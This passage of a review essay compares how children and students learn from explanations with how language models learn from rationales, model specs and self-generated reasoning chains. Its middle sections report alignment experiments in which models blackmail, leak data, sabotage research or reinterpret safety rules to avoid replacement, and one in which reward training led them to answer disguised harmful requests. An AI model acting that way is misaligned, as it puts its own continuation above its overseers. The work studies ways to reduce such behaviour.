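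Two later studies ran several tests of this kind. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned three small models on commonsense questions, with an explanation either before or after each answer. A larger model wrote the explanations after seeing the right answers. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic, using ratings and explanations from other models. Real explanations improved the predicted ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating that Shah and colleagues tried. The team then replaced the explanations with random words.

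The table compares the replacements with answers alone. The figures for Ross and colleagues come from questions where natural cues are misleading, and those for Shah and colleagues from naturalness ratings, averaged over six datasets.

| Study | Text used instead of the explanation | Effect of replacement | Effect of real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Random explanations from any room | No benefit | Large benefit |
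| Ross and colleagues | Explanations of other examples, after the answer | −2.5 points | +2.0 points |
| Ludan and colleagues | Explanations of other examples with the same answer, before the answer | +2.9 points | +10.3 points |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | The right explanation with its words shuffled, after the answer | +7.1 points | +8.3 points |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | The right explanation with its words shuffled, before the answer | −32.2 points | +5.0 points |
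| Shah and colleagues | Random words taken from all the explanations | 11% less error | 30% less error |
| Shah and colleagues | Random dictionary words | No clear benefit on three of six datasets | 30% less error |

In experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues, accuracy averaged 64.9% with answers alone, 69.9% with explanations before the answer and 73.2% with explanations after it. A model's answer can't benefit from tokens written afterwards, so the gain on these questions didn't require extra computation at the time of answering.

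Wadhwa and colleagues also put meaningless placeholder tokens before GPT-2's answers. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 placeholders, eventually fell with more, and never reached the level achieved with real explanations. Extra computation probably matters more for problems like those of Ballout and colleagues, where each step depends on the result of the one before. The human counterpart is working something out on paper, which helps a person answer whether or not a teacher has explained anything, so we can infer little from it about how people learn from explanations.

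Shah and colleagues favour the view that explanations help partly through regularisation. Without explanations, their models often began to do worse on test conversations after one pass through the training data, while models trained with explanations stayed stable. This may be because long explanations, like worked steps, account for most of the training loss, so the model fits the ratings more slowly. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) also found that fine-tuning with explanations reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy that overfitting causes, though it sometimes lowered performance.

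If regularisation were the main cause, though, any text should help. Random dictionary words did not clearly help on half of the datasets, and the mismatched explanations in Ross and colleagues' study mostly did harm. Shah and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of regularisation, because they compared the random words after only one pass through the data, before most of the overfitting would have appeared. Ludan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant explanations distract a model from the cue. That fits poorly with one of their results, in which the model tended to answer against the cue instead of ignoring it.

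Regularisation has no clear human counterpart. For example, we would not expect a clerk to get better at pricing orders by copying out random words after each one.

The replacements generally helped more when they kept more of the right explanation's words. Shuffled explanations, which keep all the words, retained most of the benefit when they came after the answer. When they came before it, the results were very bad, probably because the model had to write its own jumbled text before answering. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, random words from the whole set of explanations kept about a third of the benefit. These words were not quite meaningless, because they included some that people use to judge conversations.

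Wadhwa and colleagues went further and kept only a few words from each explanation. Words that strongly influenced a model's answer worked as well as the full explanation, whatever order they were in. Words chosen with Word2Vec, an older method of measuring similarity in meaning, brought no benefit on average. On the one set of questions where people chose the words, the gain was less than half that from words chosen by influence.

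Ross and colleagues trained a model on different explanations for the same commonsense questions. Explanations of why the right answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1. These still lowered accuracy when they were cut to the same maximum length. Explanations of wrong options contain many words about those options, so this result also suggests that the model learns links between words in the question and words in the explanation.

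Studies of the models' internals have not settled how this happens. Wadhwa and colleagues found that GPT-2 became confident of its answer in earlier layers when trained with explanations. Shah and colleagues found that Mistral 7B stayed uncertain through more layers and became more confident only in the last one, which they interpret as deliberation.

Of the possible causes, content has the closest human counterpart, because explanations can show people which features of a case matter. But people normally learn this from the meaning of the sentence, whereas the small models learned nearly as much when its words were shuffled. A clerk might notice "battery" in a jumbled sentence, but would not learn from it that the battery overrides the £50 threshold. The model experiments also scored only the answers. In people, explanations did more for conceptual knowledge, so a closer comparison would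 test whether a model trained with explanations can say why an answer is right, or work out what would change if the rule changed.

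## Explaining why a rule exists

A clerk who knows why the shop has its battery exception can handle cases the rule doesn't mention. If a customer offers to collect a battery from the shop, there is no carrier to pay, so the charge has no purpose. Such cases are common with rules of conduct, because nobody can list every situation in which honesty matters or someone might come to harm. Learners may also want to break a rule of conduct, which is rarely true of a rule of arithmetic. Explaining a rule could therefore help by showing learners how far it extends, or by making them more willing to follow it.

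### Children and forbidden toys

In an experiment that the psychologist Ross Parke published in 1969, young boys heard an unpleasant noise whenever they reached for certain attractive toys. An adult then left them alone with the toys. All the boys knew they must not touch the toys, but some had also heard that the toys might break and that the adult had no others like them. These boys touched the toys less. Without a reason, a loud noise deterred the boys more than a quieter one, and a prompt noise more than a late one, but giving a reason reduced these differences.

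Later experiments compared different reasons. Younger children responded better when told that a toy was fragile than when told that it belonged to someone else, while older children responded to both reasons. Leon Kuczynski (1983) gave nine- and ten-year-olds a dull task and told them not to look at some nearby toys. After the adult left, children who had been told how looking would affect the adult kept at the task better than those told how it would affect themselves. A reason seems to work only if it appeals to something the child already understands and cares about.

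Because the experimenters decided which children heard a reason, these studies show that reasons can change children's behavior. But the tests usually involved an unfamiliar adult and came within minutes, so they are weak evidence about whether the effect lasts. Reasons also don't always work. In *The Effects of Rationales, Differential Reinforcement, and a Guided Compliance Procedure*, neither giving two preschoolers reasons to follow an instruction nor rewarding them made them more likely to follow it, but physically guiding them through the task did. Two children is a very small sample, although earlier research had also found reasons ineffective for this purpose. Following an instruction while an adult watches also differs from leaving a toy alone when nobody is there.

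### Parents who explain

Most research on giving reasons in real families concerns what Martin Hoffman called induction, in which a parent points out how the child's behaviour has affected someone else. Hoffman contrasted it with threats and punishment, and with withdrawing affection. In his account, induction draws the child's attention to the other person's distress, and the child feels empathy and then guilt. The child later remembers the idea that hurting people is wrong but forgets that it came from a parent, and so treats it as their own. Hoffman thought some pressure from the parent helps because it gets the child to listen, but too much makes the child think about the punishment instead.

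Studies that followed this idea generally found that children whose parents used more induction showed more guilt and more consideration for others. This evidence is correlational, and considerate children may be easier to reason with. In one diary study, 40 mothers recorded how they responded to fighting and disobedience over four weeks. Mothers who punished more had toddlers who misbehaved more, but the correlation was even stronger for responses other than punishment, probably because children who misbehave more give their parents more occasions to respond in any way.

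The same diaries offer some support for Hoffman's point about pressure. After a mother combined reasoning with punishment, an average of 20 waking hours passed before the next fight, compared with about nine after either alone. But the mothers chose their own responses and may have combined the two in particular situations. A later study of 102 mothers and toddlers separated types of misbehaviour to try to account for this. According to Oklahoma State University's *Effective parenting research supports multiple techniques*, reasoning was the least effective immediate response to toddlers who hit or defied their mothers. Two months later, however, frequent reasoning had worked best for the same children.

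Randomised experiments with parents could settle the matter, but there are few. In *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, Leijten, Gardner and colleagues (2018) searched for trials that changed a single parenting behaviour and measured whether children did as they were told. Only four behaviours had more than one such trial, and giving reasons was not among them. Time-out had an effect size of 1.72 on observed compliance (measured as *d*, which is similar to *g*), and briefly ignoring the child had one of 0.36. Praise had no reliable effect. Almost all the trials lasted a single session, so they would have missed the delayed benefit that the toddler study suggests. Leijten and colleagues also point out that observers can find it hard to tell whether a child is complying willingly or only to avoid punishment.

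There is good experimental evidence that a suitable reason can help a child resist temptation for a short time. There is more evidence that reasons shape character over years, but it is of a weaker kind. In experiments on models, researchers can assign reasons at random, as Parke did with children, and can also control the rest of the training data.

### Teaching a model the reasons before the behaviour

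Developers usually teach a model how to behave by fine-tuning it on conversations in which an assistant behaves well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, argue that such examples often fit several rules or values at once, so a model can learn the wrong one. They add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that explain what its model spec asks for and why. Fine-tuning on examples then teaches the model to act on the spec.

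Li and colleagues first tried this on preferences about cheese. They wrote two specs that favoured the same cheeses, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. Nothing in those conversations distinguished one reason from the other.

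The two models then gave different answers on subjects unrelated to cheese. The model with the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The model with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not fine-tuned on cheese showed these values less strongly. The design resembles the odd-one-out task of Lampinen and colleagues, in which explanations determined whether agents learned to choose by colour, shape or texture.

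Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models as closely as they could without all the original data and code. They work at Arcadia Impact and Resolution, outside the companies that build the largest models. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American directly, whatever it later learns about cheese. The more interesting claim is that the documents change what the model learns from the cheese conversations. To test it, the team measured how much the documents changed a value *T* with the cheese conversations, and subtracted how much they changed it without them:

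$$[T_{\text{docs, cheese}} - T_{\text{no docs, cheese}}] - [T_{\text{docs, no cheese}} - T_{\text{no docs, no cheese}}]$$

A result above zero means the two kinds of training did more together than expected from their separate effects. Asterisks mark results clearly above zero.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | +0.16* |
| Gemma | +0.12* | +0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | +0.09* |
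| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.20* | +0.01 |
| Granite | +0.08* | +0.06* |

Baines and colleagues call the effect small and inconsistent. Llama, the family used in the original experiment, showed it for America but not for affordability, while Nemo showed it for affordability but not for America. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance. The experiment shows that the reasons given for a preference can determine how a model generalises from it, but a developer couldn't rely on this for any particular model and value.

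### Behaviour when the model's own replacement is at stake

The more important tests by Li and colleagues concerned agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own with tools takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test scenarios, the model handles a company's email, encounters information that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations of one question and one answer, so the test required transfer to a very different situation.

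The spec for this experiment gave reasons at length. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that its ends justify its means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

As a baseline, the team used a version of deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2024. In its supervised stage, a model answers questions with the developer's rules in its input and reasons in its chain of thought about how they apply. The developer then removes the rules from the input and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers. The baseline left out the reinforcement learning that follows in the full method. The table shows the share of tests in which models took harmful actions, along with figures from Baines and colleagues, who reran the tests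 on the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Repeated | Qwen3-32B | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the spec | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Deliberative alignment baseline | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Baines and colleagues redid the fine-tuning, starting from the released document-trained models, and got rates of 6% and 11%. The main result therefore holds up much better than the one about cheese. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. Models trained on the documents and then on answers without chains of thought also did better than models trained only on answers with chains of thought.

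Part of this advantage may disappear with more fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 reached a similar result using about a fortieth of the examples. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth of the examples when they had no chains of thought and a tenth when they did. These ratios don't count the documents, which are also training data. With enough examples, the deliberative alignment baseline caught up on Qwen3, and both methods reduced harmful actions almost to zero. The test was then too easy to show whether any difference remained.

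A child in Parke's experiment heard a sentence or two, whereas these models needed tens of millions of tokens. The reasons given to the children also appealed to concerns they already had, such as not breaking things. The models' training documents had to supply much of the outlook as well as the rule, so they are more like an upbringing than a single explanation.

### Rules with reasons and rules with more rules

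Developers disagree about how much a model spec should explain. Some think a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't cover. Others think values are too vague to constrain behaviour, and that a longer, more explicit list of rules would cover more cases. Li and colleagues trace to this dispute some of the differences between two 2025 documents, OpenAI's Model Spec, which leans towards rules, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which leans towards judgement.

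The team compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, and the second added the values and motives behind each. The third divided each rule into many subrules, which made the spec as long as the second. This control is important because any benefit from the reasons might otherwise have come from the extra text about each rule. The documents and fine-tuning data had the same number of tokens in every condition.

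Adding reasons and adding subrules both made the Qwen models less likely to take harmful actions, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that only reasons let a model generalise. Reasons did work better against policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. With bare rules, this appeared in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Subrules reduced these rates to 12% and 2%, and reasons reduced them to 2% and 0%. A reason may make it harder to read a rule in a way that defeats its purpose, while a subrule gives the model more wording to reinterpret.

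In a later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found no such advantage. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions, again with the same five rules. The first constitution gave no reasons. The second said that the model should follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third based four of the five rules on loyalty to the United States. For instance, it told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

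Training included documents, examples and reinforcement learning that rewarded following the constitution. When asked to explain a choice, the models cited the constitution or American interests, depending on which reason they had learned. The team then rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems and used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering them. All three models became about equally willing to answer. They also argued about equally often, and in the same way, that the rule against harm did not apply.

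That last result conflicts with what Li and colleagues found about policy misuse, but differences between the studies could explain why. Li and colleagues did not go on to reward the models for breaking the rules. The studies also used different kinds of reasons. American prestige does little to explain why helping someone use stolen credit cards is wrong, and the model had no attachment to American interests before training. If reasons have to connect with something the learner already values, as the experiments with children suggest, loyalty to a country was a poor choice. Khursheed and colleagues also trained each constitution only once, so they could have missed a modest difference. Their result is good evidence against the view that any reason will do, but weaker evidence about reasons that explain the harm.

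### Correct actions with and without ethical reasoning

Another way to teach reasons is to put them in the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to reduce agentic misalignment in Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

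The team first generated thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. It fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses, after a language model had filtered out any in which the assistant did something wrong. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. The team then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. These responses discussed ethics more, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

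The next dataset was much less like the tests. Users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave considered answers. It had nothing to gain, and its survival was never in question. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. The assistant won't choose a number, but it discusses why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers and suggests faster ways to get a human decision.

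| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, correct actions | 30M tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30M tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 85M tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3M tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. It also led to better results on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests had improved results on the tests themselves but not on this assessment.

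### Better responses, wider coverage or a new character

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their comparisons don't quite isolate the reasons because other features of the responses changed too. The responses behind the 15% figure also included reasons. In one quoted example, an AI that inspects ships' propellers refuses to sabotage a rival because doing so would compromise its integrity. The instruction that produced the better responses also told the model to be transparent, to argue openly against unjust rules and to leave final decisions to humans. Any of these might have helped, even without a fuller explanation.

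The same difficulty affects the step that mattered most in producing the advice data, in which another copy of Claude rewrote the assistant's response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible. Without this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, almost the rate before training. Leaving out Claude's earlier improvements to the users' questions made no clear difference. The quality of the answers was evidently crucial, but the rewriting could change the advice as well as the reasons for it. A cleaner test would keep the advice fixed and replace only the reasons, just as some experiments on explanations of answers replaced the explanations with random words.

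The amount of data is easier to rule out, because the results were similar when the team cut several datasets to exactly 8,000 conversations each. Variety is harder to rule out, because training on a wider range of situations can improve conduct even without reasons. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to their reinforcement learning conversations. The tools were of no use for the tasks, and the users' requests stayed the same, but misbehaviour in the tests fell faster. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits, and the models improved on dozens of tests, including outside the areas they had practised. Subrules had also helped Li and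 colleagues' models by covering more cases. The advice data might therefore have worked partly because it contained a range of dilemmas.

A third possibility is that training changes the model's picture of what kind of character it is. A language model has read many stories about AI, many with machines that turn against people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining affects this picture, and that tendencies formed there may be hard to overwrite later. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the test scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and continued them the way such a story usually goes. In one test, misbehaviour was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

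To change this picture, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented stories about AIs that behaved well. Misbehaviour fell, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or anything else in the tests. Combined with documents about the constitution, the stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But they also described the characters' motives and decisions, so they taught reasons along with character. The researchers say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well.

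Evidence from OpenAI makes the character explanation less convincing, at least as a general account. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs that chose either good or bad actions. The texts, from Tice and colleagues, included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. The copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good AIs did best and the copy trained on bad ones did worst, as expected. In most conversation tests, the two differed little, and both did at least as well as a copy trained without such documents. In tests with tools, the averages for all three were about the same.

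If the model were imitating the characters it had read about, reading about bad AIs should have made it behave worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making questions of good and bad conduct more prominent, whatever the AIs in them did. In the blackmail test, however, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did better. Anthropic's stories also had a large effect on that test, so the two companies' findings don't completely conflict. OpenAI's documents also described AIs in general, whereas many of Anthropic's were about Claude.

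This explanation has no obvious counterpart in the experiments with children. A child who hears why a toy is off limits does not need to work out whether the reason applies to them or to a character in a story, but a model may learn a fact about "Claude" without applying it to its own answers. Kutasov and colleagues found such a gap even in Claude Opus 4.5, which described its beliefs differently when asked about "Claude" than when asked about "you".

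### Rules without examples, and examples that conflict

The strongest argument for teaching reasons is that they should help in cases the examples don't cover. Baines and colleagues tested part of this claim with an invented trading world, in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who chose the cheapest crew. Another described clerks who followed a charter, under which price doesn't matter and crews with fewer voyages that year get priority. The instructions for writing these documents described the clerk's main aim as applying the charter exactly. The experiment was therefore more a test of whether documents can give a model a motive than of whether explaining the rules helps.

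Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the seven charter rules that could decide a case. The models learned those five perfectly with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised success from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents only described the two rules instead of working through cases. In an invented programming language, fine-tuning on four rules reduced the models' use of four others that they had learned from documents, from 75% to 50% in the largest model. Descriptions helped the models apply rules that fine-tuning had not demonstrated, but not enough to replace demonstrations.

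Conflicting examples were a more serious problem. After fine-tuning on cases in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of cases where they differed. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured price, the model followed the charter in only 13% of those cases, despite 190 million tokens of training on the documents. It could still describe the charter, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit.

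The reasons in Li and colleagues' spec gave more protection, though it was incomplete. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradict that spec, misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, it reached 65%. When 20% of the examples were contradictory, the model with the documents misbehaved as often as it had before any training on the spec. Qwen3 was more resistant and did not return to that level until 80% of the examples were contradictory.

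The results for later reinforcement learning are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about the constitution survived it, but their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. At OpenAI, reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding removed most of the difference between the effects of good and bad documents. When Baines and colleagues rewarded a Gemma model in the trading world for choices on which price and charter agreed, the documents had much less influence than after supervised fine-tuning. Whether the benefits last seems to depend on what the later training rewards.

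These results also complicate a finding that Kutasov and colleagues took as a sign of understanding. Their models that remembered more of the constitution also committed less blackmail. But some of the models had trained on many more documents than others, which could have improved both their recall and their behavior. The charter experiments show that a model can remember parts of a document without following it. In some chains of thought, the Gemma model quoted the charter word for word, used it to rule out some of the crews, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

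## Explanations the learner writes

A clerk who studies the solved £80 order may work out on their own why the battery matters. Psychologists call this self-explanation, in which learners make sense of material by producing an explanation instead of reading or hearing one. Developers now have a method that looks similar, because language models write much of their own training text, including the reasoning that leads to an answer. The two look most alike when the learner already has the right answer and only has to explain it, but in that case children and models have shown opposite results.

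### Students who explained to themselves

Chi, Bassok and colleagues began this line of research with *Self-Explanations* (1989). Eight students learned Newtonian mechanics from a textbook over several weeks. When they reached three worked examples, the researchers invited them to explain what they understood after every line. The examples left much unexplained. One told students to treat the knot joining three strings as "the body" without saying why to choose the knot over the block hanging from it.

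The researchers then compared the four students who did best on later problems with the four who did worst. The best four averaged 82% on those problems and had given 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 46% and 2.8 for the worst four. The comparison included only eight students and had no control group, so the stronger students may simply have had more to say.

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues had fourteen eighth-graders read 101 sentences about blood circulation and explain each one, while ten others read the passage twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and 22 among those who reread. On the hardest questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One of these questions was why a hole in the septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart, would make the oxygen supply less efficient.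 The students had read only that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, but one added, while explaining, that it was like a wall that stops the blood from getting mixed up.

The students who explained spent an average of two hours and five minutes on the passage, while the others spent an hour and six minutes. The researchers also asked the students who explained extra questions about what parts of the circulatory system were for. Some of the benefit may have come from the additional time and questions rather than from explaining.

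### Gaps, prior knowledge and patterns

According to the review *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications*, learners can use explaining to notice gaps in what they know, connect new material with what they already believe, and look for a broad generalisation that covers the material.

Some direct evidence supports the first two. A later analysis of the physics study found that the textbook stated only 50–60% of the rules needed for the problems, so students had to construct the others. In the circulation study, at least 30% of explanations combined the text with something the student already knew. About a quarter of explanations were wrong, but this did not seem to reduce learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation makes a belief explicit, so a later sentence can contradict it. One student believed that blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body,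 but corrected himself when he read that it returns to the heart first.

Williams and Lombrozo (2010) tested whether explaining helps people find patterns in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*. People studied pictures of robots from two invented categories. Body shape was an obvious clue, but it gave the wrong category for a quarter of the robots. Foot shape was less noticeable but always gave the right one. People who explained why each robot belonged to its category were more likely to discover the rule about feet than people who described the robots, thought aloud or studied as they liked. The describers remembered more details of individual robots than the explainers did, so explaining had evidently not just made people pay more attention to everything.

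If explaining makes people look for a broad pattern, it should cause trouble when the pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) confirmed this in *The Hazards of Explanation*. When a pattern fitted most but not all of the items, people who explained took longer to learn the categories because they kept applying the pattern to the exceptions. A clerk who looks for one principle behind a month of past orders might settle on the £50 threshold and treat the battery orders as mistakes. This finding is more useful than most on self-explanation for a comparison with models, because it predicts harm as well as benefit.

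### The size of the benefit and how long it lasts

Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 effects of asking learners to explain and found an average effect size of 0.55, which Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) describes as medium. The effect was larger when people studied a text (0.79) than when they solved problems (0.48) or studied worked examples (0.36). It was 0.87 for prompts to develop a concept and 0.42 for prompts to justify something. Asking learners to explain the state of their own understanding had an effect of only 0.19, not reliably different from zero. The British Psychological Society points out that such a prompt doesn't require learners to connect the parts of what they are studying.

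Most of these comparisons tested people soon after learning. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) separated immediate tests from delayed ones. Asterisks mark effects reliably above zero.

| What the test measured | Same day | One week to one month later |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a procedure | 0.28* | 0.13 |
| Understanding concepts | 0.33* | −0.05 |
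| Transfer of a procedure to new kinds of problem | 0.46* | 0.32* |

The second column is uncertain because only nine experiments included a delayed test. Still, transfer held up best, which would make sense if explaining helps people find a general rule. The classroom evidence is also thin. Of the seven classroom experiments, four used computer-based lessons and three took place at universities. They suggest a benefit for procedures (0.38, narrowly short of statistical significance) but no clear benefit for concepts.

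Self-explanation also takes time that learners could spend in other ways. In one experiment, it took 75 minutes, compared with 45 for the control group. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), in *Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?*, gave some children extra problems to fill the time that others spent explaining, and the advantage of explaining shrank to a modest one on some parts of the test. However, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues did not find a reliably smaller effect in studies that equalised time. They also report that children who had been taught what the equals sign means gained nothing more from explaining.

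It is unclear whether learners have to produce the explanation themselves. Doing so helped the students of electric fields more than reading someone else's explanation, but in mathematics the two have worked about equally well. If the effort of producing an explanation matters, there is no obvious equivalent of that effort in a model.

### Explaining an answer that is already known

Self-explanation can fail to help when learners explain their own mistakes. Robert Siegler (1995) studied five-year-olds who had trouble with number conservation, the principle that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. All the children attempted each problem and then found out the right answer. Some explained their own answer before they knew whether it was right. Others explained the correct answer when asked how the experimenter had known it. According to Rittle-Johnson and colleagues,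 the children who explained correct answers later solved substantially more problems. Those who explained their own answers did no better than children who explained nothing, probably because they spent much of the time justifying errors.

Developers of language models have used a similar technique for a different purpose. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced the self-taught reasoner (STaR), a way for a model to produce its own training data. It works in rounds:

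1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each problem.
2. A program keeps the chains that end in the right answer.
3. For each failed problem, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a chain that leads to it.
4. The developer removes the hints and fine-tunes the model on all the successful chains.

In step 3, the model is shown the answer and asked to write a chain that reaches it, which produces an answer-conditioned chain. Without this step, the model would learn only from problems it could already solve. Adding it raised accuracy on a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%. Other developers adopted the idea, assuming that a chain with the right answer is good training material however the model came to write it.

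### Training on answer-conditioned chains

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. For each of 935 mathematics problems, the model Qwen3-8B wrote one chain after seeing only the problem, and another after also seeing the correct answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. The team applied the usual check, keeping only chains with correct answers, and then fine-tuned one copy of the same model on each set, with just the problem as the prompt. Both sets covered the same problems.

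The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The copy trained on chains written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on answer-conditioned chains scored 78.9%. The 16.2-point loss is an average over three training runs, with losses of 15.6, 16.6 and 16.4 points.

The table breaks the result down by difficulty. The points lost come from unrounded scores.

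| Test | Points lost | Answer shown | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school word problems) | 4.9 | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| MATH-500, level 1 (easiest) | 0.0 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| MATH-500, level 2 | 14.1 | 84.1% | 98.1% |
| MATH-500, level 3 | 14.9 | 83.5% | 98.4% |
| MATH-500, level 4 | 21.4 | 74.2% | 95.6% |
| MATH-500, level 5 (hardest) | 18.9 | 70.9% | 89.8% |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 10.2 | 38.5% | 48.7% |
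| AIME (olympiad qualifying problems) | 27.2 | 44.4% | 71.7% |

The loss generally grows with difficulty, though not at every step. That makes sense if the training damaged the model's ability to search for an answer, because the easiest problems need little searching.

Length could also have explained the result, because the model wrote about 5,800 fewer characters per chain when it saw the answer. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each chain written without the answer to the length of the matching chain written with it, kept the correct answer, and trained another copy of the model on the shortened chains. That copy scored 95.0%, so shorter chains were not the problem.

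Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly all of these problems, which left little room for improvement. A weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, started at 79.6%. It reached 89.7% after training on its own chains written without the answer, and 82.4% after training on answer-conditioned ones. Answer-conditioned chains therefore still helped this model, but by only 2.8 points instead of 10.1. Developers of weaker models could easily have missed the problem because accuracy still went up.

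### Answers that come too early

Stating the answer too early may be part of the problem. Lee and colleagues found that 47.4% of the answer-conditioned chains stated the final answer within the first fifth of their reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the chains written without access to the answer.

To test whether early answers caused the harm, the team divided the answer-conditioned chains into those that stated the answer early and those that didn't. In the first training run, a copy trained on the early group scored 64.2% and a copy trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Early answers might be more common on certain problems, so the team also trained copies on chains written without the answer for the same two groups of problems. These scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems explained almost none of the gap.

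The researchers then deleted one line from each chain in the early group, the line that first gave the answer. That line made up about 1.4% of a typical chain, but accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8% without it. Most of the harm had come from that line, and the rest of the reasoning must have been largely usable.

The fine-tuned model learned to give its final answer early. On new problems, where it could not see the answer, it did so in 48.7% of its chains, compared with 36.5% for the copy trained on the other set. Its chains were longer, which explains part of the difference, because the first fifth of a longer chain contains more text. The longer chains are also a sign of trouble, because this copy had trained on shorter chains than the other. It failed to produce an answer within the limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy.

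Across eight models, the loss from answer-conditioned training ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. The loss was larger when seeing the answer caused a bigger increase in how often the model stated it early, with a correlation of 0.96. The team used this pattern to predict the losses of several models before training them. For one from an unrelated family, the predicted loss was 17.4 points and the actual loss was 17.6. Eight models is a small sample, however, and the analysis omits a ninth because it broke down after both kinds of training.

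### Seeing the answer and arguing towards it

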